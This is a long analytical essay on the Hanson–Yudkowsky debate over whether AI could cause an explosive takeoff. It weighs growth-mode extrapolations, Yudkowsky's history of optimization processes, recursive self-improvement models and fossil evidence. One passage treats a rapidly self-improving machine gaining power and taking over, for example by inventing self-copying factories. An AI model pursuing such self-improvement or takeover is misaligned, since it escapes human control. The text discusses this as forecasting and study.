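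The method depends heavily on its assumptions, because two cases are too few to correct them much. Erdil calculates that the middle 80% of outcomes runs from about 30 years to more than 1,100 years from now. He also tried a Pareto distribution, which allows for an occasional extremely long mode. The chance of a transition within two doublings then falls to about 5%, and the median rises from 11 more doublings to about 175. Erdil preferred the first version, partly because thousands of doublings may be physically impossible. That reason is sensible, but it comes from outside the growth record.

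Brian Holtz objected that calling two events "phase shifts" takes for granted that one underlying law produced them both and will produce a third. He argued that two transitions can be equally important without having a common cause, and he did not see why they should follow a simple formula. Erdil answered that every forecast needs some model. The usual model assumes that growth will keep fluctuating around its present average, and he thought thousands of years of data refute it, because the average has changed so much. He considered the methodology of Hanson's paper poor but its general approach sound.

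Erdil and Holtz both have a point. Erdil's reply is a good answer to anyone who treats steady growth as the safe assumption, but it doesn't narrow the range of dates. Holtz's doubt applies more strongly to Hanson's projected doubling time, which is based on only two speed-ups.

Erdil later became less sure that the modes were separate. A commenter showed him estimates that British output grew by 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781 and by 2% a year from then until the early 1900s. At 0.6% a year, output doubles in a little over a century, which is much too fast for Hanson's farming mode and much too slow for his industrial one. Erdil had placed the start of the British transition in the seventeenth century. He accepted that the figures fit a smoother change better, and that the picture was less clear than he had thought.

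### What each reading does to the forecast

If growth did come in modes, Hanson's projection still works as a rough guess, though the weak prehistoric figures make it less precise. Erdil noted that the hunting era may have begun around 200,000 BC, ten times more recently than Hanson assumed. With the same number of doublings, hunters would have doubled every 22,000 years, and farming would have grown about 25 times as fast as hunting instead of 250. A similar speedup today would cut the economy's doubling time from 15 years to seven months, instead of three weeks.

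Smooth acceleration leads to growth as fast as in Hanson's version, but with more warning. With Roodman's *b*, an economy that has just doubled in 19 years doubles next in 13, then in nine, then in six, and reaches a doubling time of one month after about 40 years. People would see the fast growth coming for decades, whereas in Hanson's version they would have only a few years' warning.

Hanson's series of growth modes also leads to infinity if extended far enough, as Roodman pointed out. If the economy doubles every two weeks in the next mode, and the mode lasts nine doublings, it would end in about four months. In a following mode 150 times as fast, the economy would double every couple of hours, and the mode would end within a day. Hanson stopped at one more mode because he thought an endless series unreasonable. He is probably right, but the growth record itself gives no reason to stop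 there.

Garfinkel's single transition is the least helpful to Hanson, because a one-off event has no pattern to extend. Still, Garfinkel did not think that history counted against another speed-up. He thought that someone who considered only that growth had jumped twice should put the chance of it ever jumping again at more than 50%. Coefficient Giving's summary of Tom Davidson's work similarly argues that growth has sped up a great deal before, and that 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out another speed-up.

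More recent work on AI and growth mostly uses the record as evidence for Kremer's loop and does not extrapolate a curve from it. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains both the long acceleration and the recent steadiness by a change in family size. For most of history, more output led to more people and so to more ideas. Then people began to have fewer children as they grew richer, which broke the loop. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, argue that AI could restore it, because an economy can use its output to make more AI workers, much as it once used food to support more people. They consider whether growth could then become about ten times as fast, as it did with the industrial revolution.

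This explains the slowdown better than bad luck does, and it shows how smooth acceleration could resume. But it also means nobody can simply extend the old curve, because the loop behind it has stopped and will restart only if AI can replace people across the economy. The forecast then comes from reasoning about what AI can do, which is an inside view, like Hanson's own argument about machine workers.

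## Yudkowsky's precedents: natural selection, brains and self-rewriting machines

Hanson, Kremer and Roodman all plotted population or output against time. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong graph for predicting what a self-improving machine would do. In "Optimization and the Singularity", his post of 23 June 2008, he wanted to compare the optimization that goes into a process with the quality of the designs that come out. If something starts doing the same work much faster, the relation between work and results may stay the same, but every curve drawn against time will give wrong predictions.

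Yudkowsky explained optimization with a car. Randomly rearranging a car's parts will almost never produce something that can carry passengers, let alone something as good as the original car. An optimization process can find such rare arrangements anyway, and his two examples were natural selection and human thought. He retold the history of the Earth as a short series of changes in what did this searching, and how. He added most of the detail in November and December 2008, in posts that now make up a good part of Hanson and Yudkowsky's collected debate.

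### The first replicator

In Yudkowsky's account, nothing did any optimizing for about nine billion years after the Big Bang. The universe contained whatever formed easily or lasted a long time, such as stars and helium atoms. A star that burned longer than its neighbours did not pass that advantage on to later stars, so improvements did not accumulate. Yudkowsky measured improbability in bits, with each bit halving the chance of something arising by chance. Something with forty bits of improbability should appear about once in a trillion random tries, and he would not expect something with a thousand bits to appear by chance anywhere in the universe.

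Then some molecule, or group of molecules, began to copy itself. Yudkowsky supposed that it had a $10^{-30}$ chance of forming by accident and went on to make ten billion copies, which raised the chance of finding it in a random sample to $10^{-20}$. He thought it mattered far more that some of the copies contained errors. A few of the faulty copies were better at copying themselves and became common, and errors in copying them then produced similar designs, so for the first time a search could build on its own successes.

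Yudkowsky cared more about the search than about the amount of material involved. Any mountain on the early Earth probably weighed far more than all the copies of the first replicator. He imagined replacing the first few tons of primitive life with a few dozen modern cells. The mass of life would shrink almost to nothing, but its history would jump ahead by billions of years, and a few easy doublings would restore the lost mass. On a graph of population or resource use, the kind Hanson relied on, the swap would look like a catastrophe.

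No earlier trend pointed to any of this. Someone who had seen only stars and planets would have had no reason to expect a squirrel. Yudkowsky thought the only way to foresee it was to work out the causes in enough detail to imagine the new kind of search. He did not claim he would have managed this himself, since even after seeing the replicator, he might have expected it to spread to the walls of its tidal pool and stop.

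Hanson accepted nearly all of this history, objecting only that life more likely than not began before the Earth did, so the wait may have been shorter than nine billion years. The first replicator is good evidence that an enormous change can come without a precedent. It is much weaker evidence about when to expect another, since someone who always predicted more of the same would have been wrong once in nine billion years. It also favours causal reasoning less clearly than Yudkowsky wanted, because he admitted that he might have failed to predict what was coming even while observing its cause.

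### The cat, the brain and the protected level

Yudkowsky divides natural selection, once it is under way, into an object level, which is whatever the process improves, and a meta level, which is the process itself. A cat, at the object level, has an immensely complicated anatomy, but the process of mutation, reproduction and selection that produced it is simple. Cats also have brains and learn a good deal, but what a cat learns is lost when it dies. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither animal worked out how, and neither could learn to do the other's job. Until recently, then, brains were products of evolution that did very little designing themselves.

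Yudkowsky compared natural selection to an interpreter, a program that carries out the instructions in another program. Changing the instructions doesn't change the interpreter, just as a better cat doesn't change how evolution works. He called a meta level "protected" when changes at the object level don't affect it in this way. Progress can still speed up, because each adaptation may make others possible. He pictured someone jumping from island to island, where good islands tend to lie near better ones but the jumper's legs never get stronger.

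Very occasionally, a change reached the meta level. Yudkowsky's standard example is sex, which added a new step to the cycle by recombining the genes of two parents. He also counted cells and DNA, with less confidence. Cells tie a set of chemicals to a common fate, and DNA stores information more accurately, but much of their importance came from opening up new designs to search. While sorting these cases, he remarked that his abstractions were "already breaking down". This is a weakness, because claims about what meta-level changes do are hard to check if the line between the levels is partly a matter of taste. Hanson tried to check one such claim against the dates of known speed-ups, and Yudkowsky replied that he had never meant anything so simple.

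Yudkowsky had a good explanation of why such changes are rare. Natural selection cannot favour a mutation for speeding up evolution a thousand generations later. The mutation has to help its carriers within a generation or two, or it dies out. So the rarity of meta-level changes is not evidence that they are hard to think of. Yudkowsky thought a good programmer would come up with something like sexual recombination within ten minutes of thinking about the problem.

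Human brains can design almost anything, and with language and writing, each generation can start from what the last one found out. Natural selection needs millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can put together a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. In Yudkowsky's dialogue *Surprised by Brains*, two observers who have never seen intelligence argue about what early humans might do. The sceptic objects that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything remarkable. The believer replies that the first replicator had no precedent either, and daringly predicts that in a billion years brains might design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as a decade.

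Yet the brain is also a protected level. People today have the same brain structures as the first farmers. Discoveries lead to further discoveries, and writing and science have changed how people think, but only by giving the same brain better instructions. The first person to discover Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs given evidence, could not rewire their own brain to follow it. Yudkowsky thought people underrate the brain because they can't see it working. Advice to test ideas by experiment is very valuable to humans, but a chimpanzee doesn't have the brain to use it.

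The last stage in the series, which had not happened, was a machine that understood its own design and could rewrite all of it, including the parts that did the rewriting. The laws of physics would still limit what it could do. Yudkowsky considered such a machine a break with everything since the first replicator.

### What sets the speed of a search

Yudkowsky used three quantities to explain why some periods of this history went faster than others. Optimization resources are what a search has to work with, such as the number of animals in a population or the power of a computer. Optimization efficiency is how much searching a process gets out of those resources, which depends on how the process works. The slope is how many better designs lie close to the present one, and how much better they are.

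Farming, for instance, mattered to optimization mainly because its surpluses could support specialized professions, but also because it greatly increased the number of people, which is a resource. More of a resource doesn't always help much. A rare mutation turns up sooner in a large population than in a small one, but once the population is large enough to try every nearby mutation, further growth makes no difference. Yudkowsky guessed that below that point the speed of evolution might rise with the logarithm of the population, so that going from a thousand animals to a million would only double it. He said he was eyeballing this and had not done the mathematics.

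An AI could change its resources far more suddenly than any animal. Yudkowsky noted that our ancestors' brains had grown about fivefold in five million years, while a successful program might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. It could also raise its efficiency by improving its code. The slope might change too, if the machine gained a general insight into how minds work and could then skip many poor designs.

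The scheme helps separate these effects, but its flexibility makes it hard to refute. A period of fast progress might come from more resources, a better process or a rich set of nearby designs, and nobody has measured any of these across the history of life. Yudkowsky acknowledged that his theory had many adjustable numbers and said he couldn't make it simpler just by wishing.

### Folding the graph

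The case for an explosion depends on what happens when a process improves the thing that drives it. Yudkowsky called this folding the graph in on itself, and in a comment in Hanson and Yudkowsky he illustrated it with a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. Suppose two barrows start one metre along a road, moving at ten centimetres a second. The labourer pushes the first at constant speed. The second moves at a speed proportional to its distance along the road, so its speed has doubled by the two-metre mark. After ten seconds the first has reached 2 metres and the second 2.7. After a minute they have reached 7 metres and about 400 metres, and after a hundred seconds, 11 metres and 22 kilometres.

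In symbols, folding replaces a rule that links progress to time with a rule that links the speed of progress to the progress already made:

$$y = f(t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{dy}{dt} = f(y)$$

If *f* multiplies its input by a constant *m*, the first equation gives a straight line, $y = mt$. The second becomes $dy/dt = my$, and its solution is the exponential $y = y_0e^{mt}$, where $y_0$ is the starting value of $y$. If $y_0$ is zero, $y$ stays at zero.

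Yudkowsky's standard required the output to improve the process repeatedly, not just once. He described a man who earns $100,000 a year, buys a bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500. This raises his income by half a per cent, once. If he instead held $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvested four-fifths of the interest, his holdings would grow by 4% a year and double about every 18 years. By this standard sex was like the single bond, because it made evolution work better but evolution did not then make a series of such improvements.

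He made the same distinction for computer chips, whose speed was then doubling about every 18 months. Chip designers already used computers, but he guessed that giving them machines from ten years in the future would only cut the 18 months to about 17. He then imagined that the designers, and the rest of the economy, were themselves programs running on the latest chips. The next doubling would still take 18 months, but each later one would take half as long as the last, as in Kremer's loop, so all of them would fit within three years. Yudkowsky said the scenario was not at all realistic. It also made the designers faster but no smarter, and greater intelligence was what interested him most.

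### Flat or explosive

Yudkowsky expected a process that feeds its improvements back into itself either to stop almost at once or to run away. He compared it to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. If each neutron leads on average to 0.9994 others, only about one four-hundredth of the original number remains after ten thousand rounds, while at 1.0006 the number grows about four hundredfold. Similarly, each improvement to an AI might lead on average to slightly less or slightly more than one further improvement. He thought the self-improving programs of his day had stalled because their average was below one.

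For an AI to improve itself steadily at a pace that people could follow, the returns would have to diminish at just the right rate throughout. Yudkowsky thought history made this even less likely. Under roughly constant natural selection, brains had improved steadily or at a slightly increasing rate. With roughly constant brains, human knowledge and technology had grown exponentially or faster. He saw no reasonable way to combine these curves and get progress at a human pace. In a postscript he became less sure about the second curve. He doubted that humanity had learned as much since 1938 as in all the time before, although he could believe it had produced more goods.

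There are more possibilities between stalling and exploding than this suggests. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets out what happens when the speed of improvement is proportional to some power of present ability. As in Kremer's equation, a power of one gives exponential growth and a higher power gives a runaway. But any power between zero and one gives progress that keeps speeding up for ever and is still slower than an exponential. For example, a third wheelbarrow could start in the same place and at the same speed as the others, but with its speed proportional to the square root of the distance. It would reach 16 metres after a minute and 36 after a hundred seconds.

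Exponential growth requires the power to be exactly one, which economists call a knife-edge, whereas a wide range of powers lies below one. A third possibility doesn't depend on the power, and would be alarming even though it is not what Yudkowsky meant by a foom. Ord points out that AI that made research ten times as fast would produce a decade of progress every year without changing the shape of the curve.

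At the other extreme, Ord finds that infinite growth is harder to get than equations like these imply. They treat improvement as continuous, but a real machine has to finish one round of improvement before it can use the results in the next. If a round can never take less than some minimum time, even a machine that gains more in every round cannot reach infinity in a finite time. Ord thinks growth could plausibly speed up while the rounds were getting shorter, settle into a very fast exponential, and eventually level off. This barely weakens Yudkowsky's argument, which didn't depend on infinite growth and assumed that physics would set a limit somewhere. The wide range of cases in which growth is slower is a bigger problem for him, and to rule them out he needs evidence that returns don't diminish quickly enough to produce them.

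### Whether each gain costs more than the last

Good's loop slows down if the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the machine's ability to find them. Yudkowsky expected people to raise an extreme case, in which each equal step in ability takes exponentially more work. If the steps take 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of work, and a machine does one unit a day at level one, two at level two, and so on, then the first step takes a day, the second five days, the third 33 and the fourth 250. There would be no intelligence explosion if designing minds were like this.

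Yudkowsky replied that even natural selection, a blind search, had not met sharply diminishing returns on the way to human-level intelligence. Roughly constant selection pressure on our ancestors had produced humans without needing exponentially more time for each step. In December he added that the later stages of human evolution did not take ten times as long as the earlier ones, and that evolution did not produce ape-like ancestors early on and then take another 800 million years to get from them to us. Nor do human brains need a thousand times as many genes as chimpanzee brains.

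This answers the extreme form of the objection fairly well. If each noticeable gain in intelligence had been ten times as hard to reach as the last, it is hard to see how evolution could have produced humans so soon after apes. But whether our ancestors improved linearly depends on the units used to measure intelligence. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved linearly on the usual Elo rating scale. Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Fossils show brain size and give some idea of behaviour, but they provide no scale of intelligence that would settle which units to use. The argument also depends mainly on how quickly a mind can find the next improvement to itself, and our ancestors provide no evidence of this because none of them tried to redesign their own minds.

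The pressure may not have been constant either. Yudkowsky allowed that selection on the brain had perhaps grown stronger in the last few million years, for instance because our ancestors came to prefer clever mates. Steady progress under increasing pressure is what we would expect to see if the gains were getting harder. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* discusses a related objection from Paul Christiano, who argues that evolution was optimizing for something very different from human dominance. It couldn't select for skills on the basis that they would matter many generations later, and an individual gains very little from passing on knowledge that benefits the group. Selection for the abilities that later built civilization might therefore have been weak for most of the period, in which case the length of the period would be a poor measure of how hard those abilities were to produce.

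This objection holds only up to a point. A new mutation that raises its carrier's expected number of offspring by a small fraction *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of spreading to everyone, and doing so takes roughly $2\ln(N)/s$ generations in a population of *N*. With an advantage of 3% in a population of half a million, it takes about 875 generations. With an advantage of 0.3%, it takes ten times as long and the mutation is only a tenth as likely to spread. If improvements to the brain had become much less useful to their owners, the brain's evolution would have nearly stopped, which did not happen.

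But this concerns usefulness for survival and reproduction, which is not the same as intelligence. A slightly cleverer ape might have far more children by outwitting the others. In *New report*, a 2013 post announcing a longer study of these questions, Yudkowsky took the growth of our ancestors' brains as evidence that a larger brain was bringing increasing benefits in fitness, probably because its wiring had improved. He did not take it as direct evidence of how intelligence increases with brain size.

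Finally, a machine or a human engineer would not search the way evolution does. Yudkowsky thought this could only help, since engineers, unlike evolution, can see ahead. He mentioned that intelligent designers might take the easy gains first and then slow down where evolution had kept going, but he dismissed this as a fairy tale invented to get a gentle takeoff. The idea has some basis, though. Ord notes that keeping chip speeds doubling has taken more and more researchers and money, partly because the remaining ideas are harder to find. These are diminishing returns to intelligent search, though much milder than the exponential kind in the objection. We can't tell from the evolution of the brain whether they are mild enough for an explosion.

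### How far he trusted the analogy

Yudkowsky did not offer any of this as a calculation. He wrote in June that a machine doing its own AI research would be "a different sort of beast" from a folded graph of the Earth's history, and that such analogies were at best good for qualitative predictions. He mostly kept to such predictions. He could well believe that a series of drugs that each added five IQ points would lead the economy to double about every seven years, since the underlying process would hardly have changed. He gave no figure for self-improving AI, and said only that it would not be limited to Hanson's one-month doubling time. In December he explained that sudden jumps and bottlenecks would make any exact forecast hopeless, because folding the curve would magnify even small irregularities.

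A reader of *Surprised by Brains* asked how its comparison between brains and AI differed from the surface analogies Yudkowsky had criticized in others. Yudkowsky replied that it was a surface analogy: "If it proved anything, the debate would have just ended." He meant it only to show how absurd human intelligence would have sounded before it existed. He added that he chose his analogies very carefully, using knowledge that the analogies did not contain.

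That is a problem for his readers, because the conclusion depends heavily on the choice of analogy. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues, for example, that humanity outpaced evolution for reasons specific to evolution. Yudkowsky's own example of the cat suggests one possible reason. Natural selection didn't pass on what individual animals learned, so the first species to keep its discoveries gained an advantage that no later optimizer can gain in the same way. Someone who thinks this was the main reason for the leap will expect much less from the next one than someone who credits better brains.

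## Farming, writing and the fossil record as a test of both histories

Hanson answered Yudkowsky's account of natural selection and brains on the day it appeared, in *Eliezer’s Meta-Level Determinism* (2008). He reasoned that if changes to the process of optimization had driven history, they should have happened when growth sped up. He then checked this against fossils and economic history, the only time in the debate that anyone tested both men's histories against the same events.

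Hanson took Yudkowsky to be ranking innovations by how much they affect the speed of growth. On this reading, growth depends most on which optimization process is dominant: natural selection, human brains with culture, or an AI that can rewrite itself. Improvements to how such a process works, such as cells, sex, writing and science, matter less. Ordinary adaptations and inventions matter least, even those that make others possible. Hanson called this view "meta-level determinism". It implied that growth had sped up most when natural selection began and when human culture began, much less with those improvements, and less again at any other time.

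Hanson said that Yudkowsky had offered no theoretical argument for this ranking. Yudkowsky, who had not stated the ranking, said he felt "a bit overinterpreted". But it was a natural reading, because he had written that when a change such as sex or science reached the meta level, history entered a new epoch and "everything proceeds faster from there".

Hanson had made a similar argument eight days earlier, that the innovations with by far the largest effects were those that changed how fast other innovations accumulated. But he identified them by looking for jumps in the growth rate, so they sped up growth by definition. Yudkowsky identified his by how the search for designs worked, so whether they also sped up growth was an open question that history might answer.

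### Five events in the fossil record

For early life, Hanson used a list of the main dramatic events in the traditional fossil record. The table adds Yudkowsky's interpretation of each event from *Life's Story Continues* (November 2008).

| Event | Billions of years ago | Yudkowsky's view |
|---|---|---|
| First cells | 3.8 | Mainly opened up new designs; whether they changed the process is "a matter of taste" |
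| Filamentous prokaryotes (simple cells in chains) | 3.5 | "Meh, so what" |
| Single-celled eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus) | 1.8 | "Meh, so what" |
| Sexual eukaryotes | 1.1 | The standard example of a change to the process |
| Metazoans (animals) | 0.6 | Opened up a huge range of designs but barely changed the process |

Hanson counted perhaps two of the five, presumably cells and sex, as improvements to natural selection. None started a new dominant process, and he thought the arrival of human culture was hardly noticeable beside them. He concluded only that the fossils did not strongly support Yudkowsky's ranking, and acknowledged that nobody should expect a close match from such a poor record.

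Even that slightly overrates the test. In Yudkowsky's account, natural selection began before there were cells, so its beginning could not have been on the list. Two readers also objected to the remark about human culture. One pointed out that the fossil record contains no pottery or large hadron colliders from before human culture. The other noted that North America's large mammals disappeared at roughly the time people arrived. The date for sex, the event that matters most to Yudkowsky's case, is also uncertain. Hanson's original post had a question mark after "Sexual", but the printed book leaves it out.

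The events are also hard to categorize. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post cited Lane and Martin (2010) on mitochondria, which supply eukaryotic cells with energy. On this account, mitochondria made much larger genomes possible, which sped up evolution and widened the range of designs it could reach. If that is right, one of the events Yudkowsky dismissed did change the process, and Hanson's count rises to three out of five. Another reader mentioned the venom genes of cone snails, which mutate very fast. If natural selection set that rate, it may have altered its own workings far more often than the few famous cases suggest.

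If everything went faster after sex appeared, later events should be closer together. The gaps between the five events are 300 million, 1.7 billion, 700 million and 500 million years, which is not much of a pattern. But Hanson's other work gives a reason to think that dates like these cannot settle the matter. For the dates, he linked to his own 1998 manuscript on "hard steps", an idea he explains in *Life Without Hard Steps?* and credits to Brandon Carter.

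A hard step is a lucky discovery so improbable that evolution would normally need far longer than a planet stays habitable to make it. We can look back only from a planet where all of them happened in time. If the steps have small chances $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots, \lambda_n$ of happening in any given year, the probability density for their happening in order at the dates $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_n$ is roughly

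$$p(t_1, t_2, \dots, t_n) \approx \lambda_1\lambda_2\cdots\lambda_n$$

The dates do not appear on the right-hand side, so every ordered set of dates is about equally likely, and the steps tend to be evenly spaced. If sex made each later step ten times as likely, but still improbable, more planets would produce intelligent life, but the typical dates on those planets would not change.

Daniel Mills and his co-authors, whose work Hanson was criticizing, think the major steps were not so improbable and had to wait for environmental changes such as rising oxygen levels. The dates would then reflect the planet's history. Under either explanation, the dates are very weak evidence about whether sex made evolution faster.

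### What caused farming and industry

Hanson thought recent history gave a clearer test. He estimated that growth had sped up by similar factors with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, whereas Yudkowsky's view seemed to imply a much larger jump for humans than for the other two.

This test could go either way because the human factor, the least certain of the three, depends on when the hunting era began, and that date is very uncertain. With Erdil's later date, the human jump becomes about 1,500-fold and the farming jump only about 25-fold, so the human jump would stand out just as Yudkowsky's view supposedly required.

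The two men also seemed to disagree about what caused the jumps. Hanson thought Yudkowsky's theory implied that culture passed between generations caused the first, writing caused farming, and scientific thinking caused industry. He said he didn't know enough about the first humans to comment, but he thought the other two explanations were wrong. Few early farmers could write, and what they wrote did little for farming. He thought people had slowly accumulated skills with plants and animals until they knew enough to live in one place. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without being particularly useful. He guessed that the key to industry was networks of science-like specialists, which could not form until the economy was large and dense enough.

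Yudkowsky had not meant that writing caused farming. He replied that farming hadn't even crossed his mind as a major innovation, and in the sequence he gives in Hanson and Yudkowsky, farming eventually leads to writing. People first notice that sowing seeds makes plants grow and tell their friends and children, which he says has no direct significance for optimization. Well-fed hunters then give way to a hundred times as many badly fed farmers, though each farmer may think slightly worse. Later, farmers produce a surplus and tax collectors steal it, which leads to governments, cities and specialized professions. Somebody in a city then invents writing.

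People in the Near East did farm for more than 5,000 years before anyone there wrote. Most of the earliest tablets record goods such as grain and livestock, which is consistent with a role for tax collectors. Hanson's remark that writing roughly coincided with farming holds only if farming is dated from when it began to dominate the economy, around 4900 BC in his model.

His own explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Farming began independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. Slowly accumulating skills don't easily explain why people with no contact started farming so close together in time, after going so long without it. The warmer climate very likely contributed.

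The inventions of the industrial revolution give some support to both Hanson and Yudkowsky. The first cotton-spinning machines required ingenuity but almost no science, while the early steam engines worked by atmospheric pressure, which scholars had been investigating since the seventeenth century.

Hanson later moved closer to Yudkowsky on causes. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* (2022), his best guess was that industry came from the rise of science in Europe, meaning long-distance networks of experts who shared techniques through mathematics and Latin. He now attributed farming to denser, more settled populations, which connected networks of travel, trade and conquest. He was fairly unsure about farming and least sure about industry. His list now began with natural selection instead of animal brains, and he credited every speed-up on it to a better way of spreading innovations.

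This is still quite different from the view Hanson had attributed to Yudkowsky. He still held that writing and computers had not changed the growth rate when they appeared, and he now said the same of sex and language. One reader objected to his emphasis on spreading. Natural selection and culture spread designs by copying them, and copying also introduces the variations that lead to new designs, so it is hard to credit a speed-up to just the spreading or just the new designs.

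The new explanation also made Hanson less sure of his own forecast. He had expected emulated brains to cause the next jump, but they would not do so mainly by spreading innovations faster. He still thought they might cause it, but now considered that a substantial departure from the pattern.

### Counting wolves and measuring evolution

Yudkowsky gave his main reply in *Observing Optimization* (November 2008). He said it had not occurred to him to derive predictions like Hanson's, and he praised Hanson for trying. But he thought growth in numbers was a poor measure of how fast a process improves its designs.

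He imagined a new kind of wolf that uses 10% more energy a day and is 20% better at hunting. It replaces the old kind because it catches more of the rabbits they both need. But there are no more rabbits than before, and each wolf now has to eat more of them, so the land supports about 9% fewer wolves. A graph of wolf numbers would show a decline just when evolution had produced a better wolf. Human inventions such as better weapons may likewise spread widely without increasing the population, and may even reduce it.

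For natural selection, Yudkowsky preferred to measure how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one after conditions change. He knew that biologists had trouble with other measures of progress. In 1966 George Williams had asked whether complexity really increases over time, and how anyone would measure it. The supposedly simple liver fluke swims to a snail, passes through several forms inside it, burrows out, waits on a blade of grass and matures inside a sheep. It is not obvious that it is less advanced than a frog. Williams also noted that fishery biologists feared "archaic" fish such as lampreys as effective competitors.

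Yudkowsky half remembered a similar argument about the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal groups that appears in fossils from about 539 million years ago. One side wondered why evolution had produced new forms so quickly then and so slowly since. The other replied that the early differences were fairly small, and look important only because those animals were the ancestors of today's major groups.

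Guo, Roper-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution during the middle Ediacaran*, estimated how quickly 2,232 physical traits and 203 genes changed along the branches of the animal family tree. The traits changed fastest just before the Cambrian and at its very beginning, with peak rates generally about ten times the background rate. The researchers consider this a modest acceleration, lasting tens of millions of years. Rates appear to fall afterwards, but the researchers have no confidence in that fall because they sampled relatively few later branches, so their results can't show whether evolution was faster then than it is today.

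They do support some of what Yudkowsky said. Developmental traits, including how cells specialize, sped up first, and he had picked out the controlled specialization of cells as the key to animals. He had also said that animals barely changed how evolution works, but he allowed that ordinary innovations could have large effects. A tenfold acceleration is therefore evidence against the ranking that Hanson attributed to him, but not against his own view. The choice of measure also matters, because how fast an animal group's genes changed barely predicted how fast its physical traits changed.

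Sex is a better test of the optimization view, because Yudkowsky did say what effects he expected it to have. He expected it to make adaptations spread faster and to raise the limit on how much genetic information natural selection can maintain against harmful mutations. A reader supplied the theory from a textbook by David MacKay. Without recombination, a genome can gain about half a bit of fitness per generation and tolerate about one error. With recombination, both figures rise to about the square root of the genome's size in bits, which is 10,000 for a genome of 100 million bits. If each bit has a chance *m* of being copied wrongly, the largest genome that selection can maintain grows from about $1/m$ bits to about $1/m^2$. The model treats each bit as contributing separately to fitness, so the gains in real organisms may well be smaller.

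Laboratory results match at least the first expectation. According to the review *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, harmful mutations can spread through yeast that does not recombine, because they share a genome with a strongly beneficial one. Recombination separates them, so selection can remove the harmful mutations and keep the beneficial one. Peabody, Li and Kao (2017), in *Sexual recombination and increased mutation rate expedite evolution of Escherichia coli*, used a bacterial strain that could recombine continuously. The populations that adapted best had both recombination and a raised mutation rate. In one case, the researchers identified a mating that had combined two beneficial mutations in a fitter descendant.

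The optimization view therefore implies testable claims about the past, and some tests have supported it. But these claims concern how quickly organisms adapt. Yudkowsky did not know what larger pattern would follow, even for a basic measure such as the number of species. Faster evolution might produce more species, but sex also keeps mixing a population's genes, which might keep it a single species.

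### Why expect the next change to speed anything up?

Hanson had already asked Yudkowsky in June why anyone should worry that a future change at the meta level would cause a speed-up if past speed-ups had nothing to do with such changes.

The experiments on sex answer part of this by showing that a change to the process can make the search faster, but they don't show that it makes anything grow faster. A takeover requires power in the world as well as good designs, and Yudkowsky had pointed out that knowledge becomes power only "at the tail end of a very long process". If this explains why sex and writing had no clear effect on growth, the same delay might hold back a machine that was rapidly improving its own design. He expected such a machine to avoid the delay by inventing tiny self-copying factories. That may be right, but it is a claim about technology, and nothing in the history of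 sex or writing supports it.

Yudkowsky replied that his view was much less simple than "meta-level determinism". In his view, changes to the process are rare, so most of history consists of ordinary innovations that open the way to others. Some of these innovations are huge, and they can even produce exponential growth by themselves. He thought that if all this had happened without recursion, people should "just imagine" what would happen with it.

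This means Yudkowsky was not being inconsistent. By his own standard, even sexual reproduction was only a single improvement to natural selection, so no past event tests what repeated redesign would do. But that also means history gives his forecast less support than he sometimes implied. Hanson also pointed out that a machine able to change its own workings might not know how to change them usefully. Yudkowsky had made the same point about weak machines, which he compared to a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain, but he expected a strong enough machine to succeed.

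Hanson eventually accepted that innovations at the meta level "may well be on average bigger" than others, though he maintained that much else mattered too, such as how many new designs an innovation opened up. But he wrote that if Yudkowsky couldn't connect his concepts to the historical record, he had better have some other data to connect them to.

Yudkowsky replied that it depended on how heavily he wanted to rely on them. To predict a doubling time, as Hanson did, he would need a close fit to the data. He wanted to ask only obvious questions, such as whether to expect rabbit fossils from before the Cambrian, or whether self-improvement would fall within the narrow range that allowed a smooth takeoff. But the second question is much harder than the first. One reader pointed out that calling the range narrow implies that someone has worked out which curves are possible and how likely each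 one is, and suggested that Yudkowsky start by presenting that analysis.

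## Chimpanzees and humans

Both men listed humans among their precedents, and Yudkowsky used the human case to argue that a small change to a mind can have an enormous effect. Chimpanzees and humans share an ancestor that lived only a few million years ago. Their DNA is very similar and their brains have almost the same parts, yet humans have walked on the Moon, and chimpanzees survive in the wild only where humans let them. If so few evolutionary changes produced so much extra power, an AI project with a slightly better design might also get very far ahead of its rivals.

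### The Believer and the Skeptic

Yudkowsky made this argument in *Surprised by Brains*, his dialogue about what early humans might do. The Believer predicts that humans will design complex machines. The Skeptic asks how they could build anything, since brains have no access to ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins. The Believer can only answer that humans will think of a way, and the Skeptic complains that this treats brains as magic.

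The Skeptic then asks why humans should outpace chimpanzees. He argues that the two species share 95% of their DNA, so nearly all the evolution that went into human brains also went into chimpanzee brains, and chimpanzees should be 95% as good at trading ideas. By the economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, humans should gain from trading with chimpanzees even if chimpanzees were worse at everything, because each side can specialize in what it does relatively best. The Believer replies that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee will take more effort than the chimpanzee's contribution is worth.

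The Believer turned out to be right, and even too cautious. The Skeptic's objections (there is no precedent, returns diminish, brains have no factories, rivals will trade) are much like the ones people raise against an intelligence explosion. They all fail in this case, so they can't be decisive. But Yudkowsky picked a case whose outcome he already knew. If the dialogue had been about dolphins or crows, which also have impressive brains, the Skeptic would have won.

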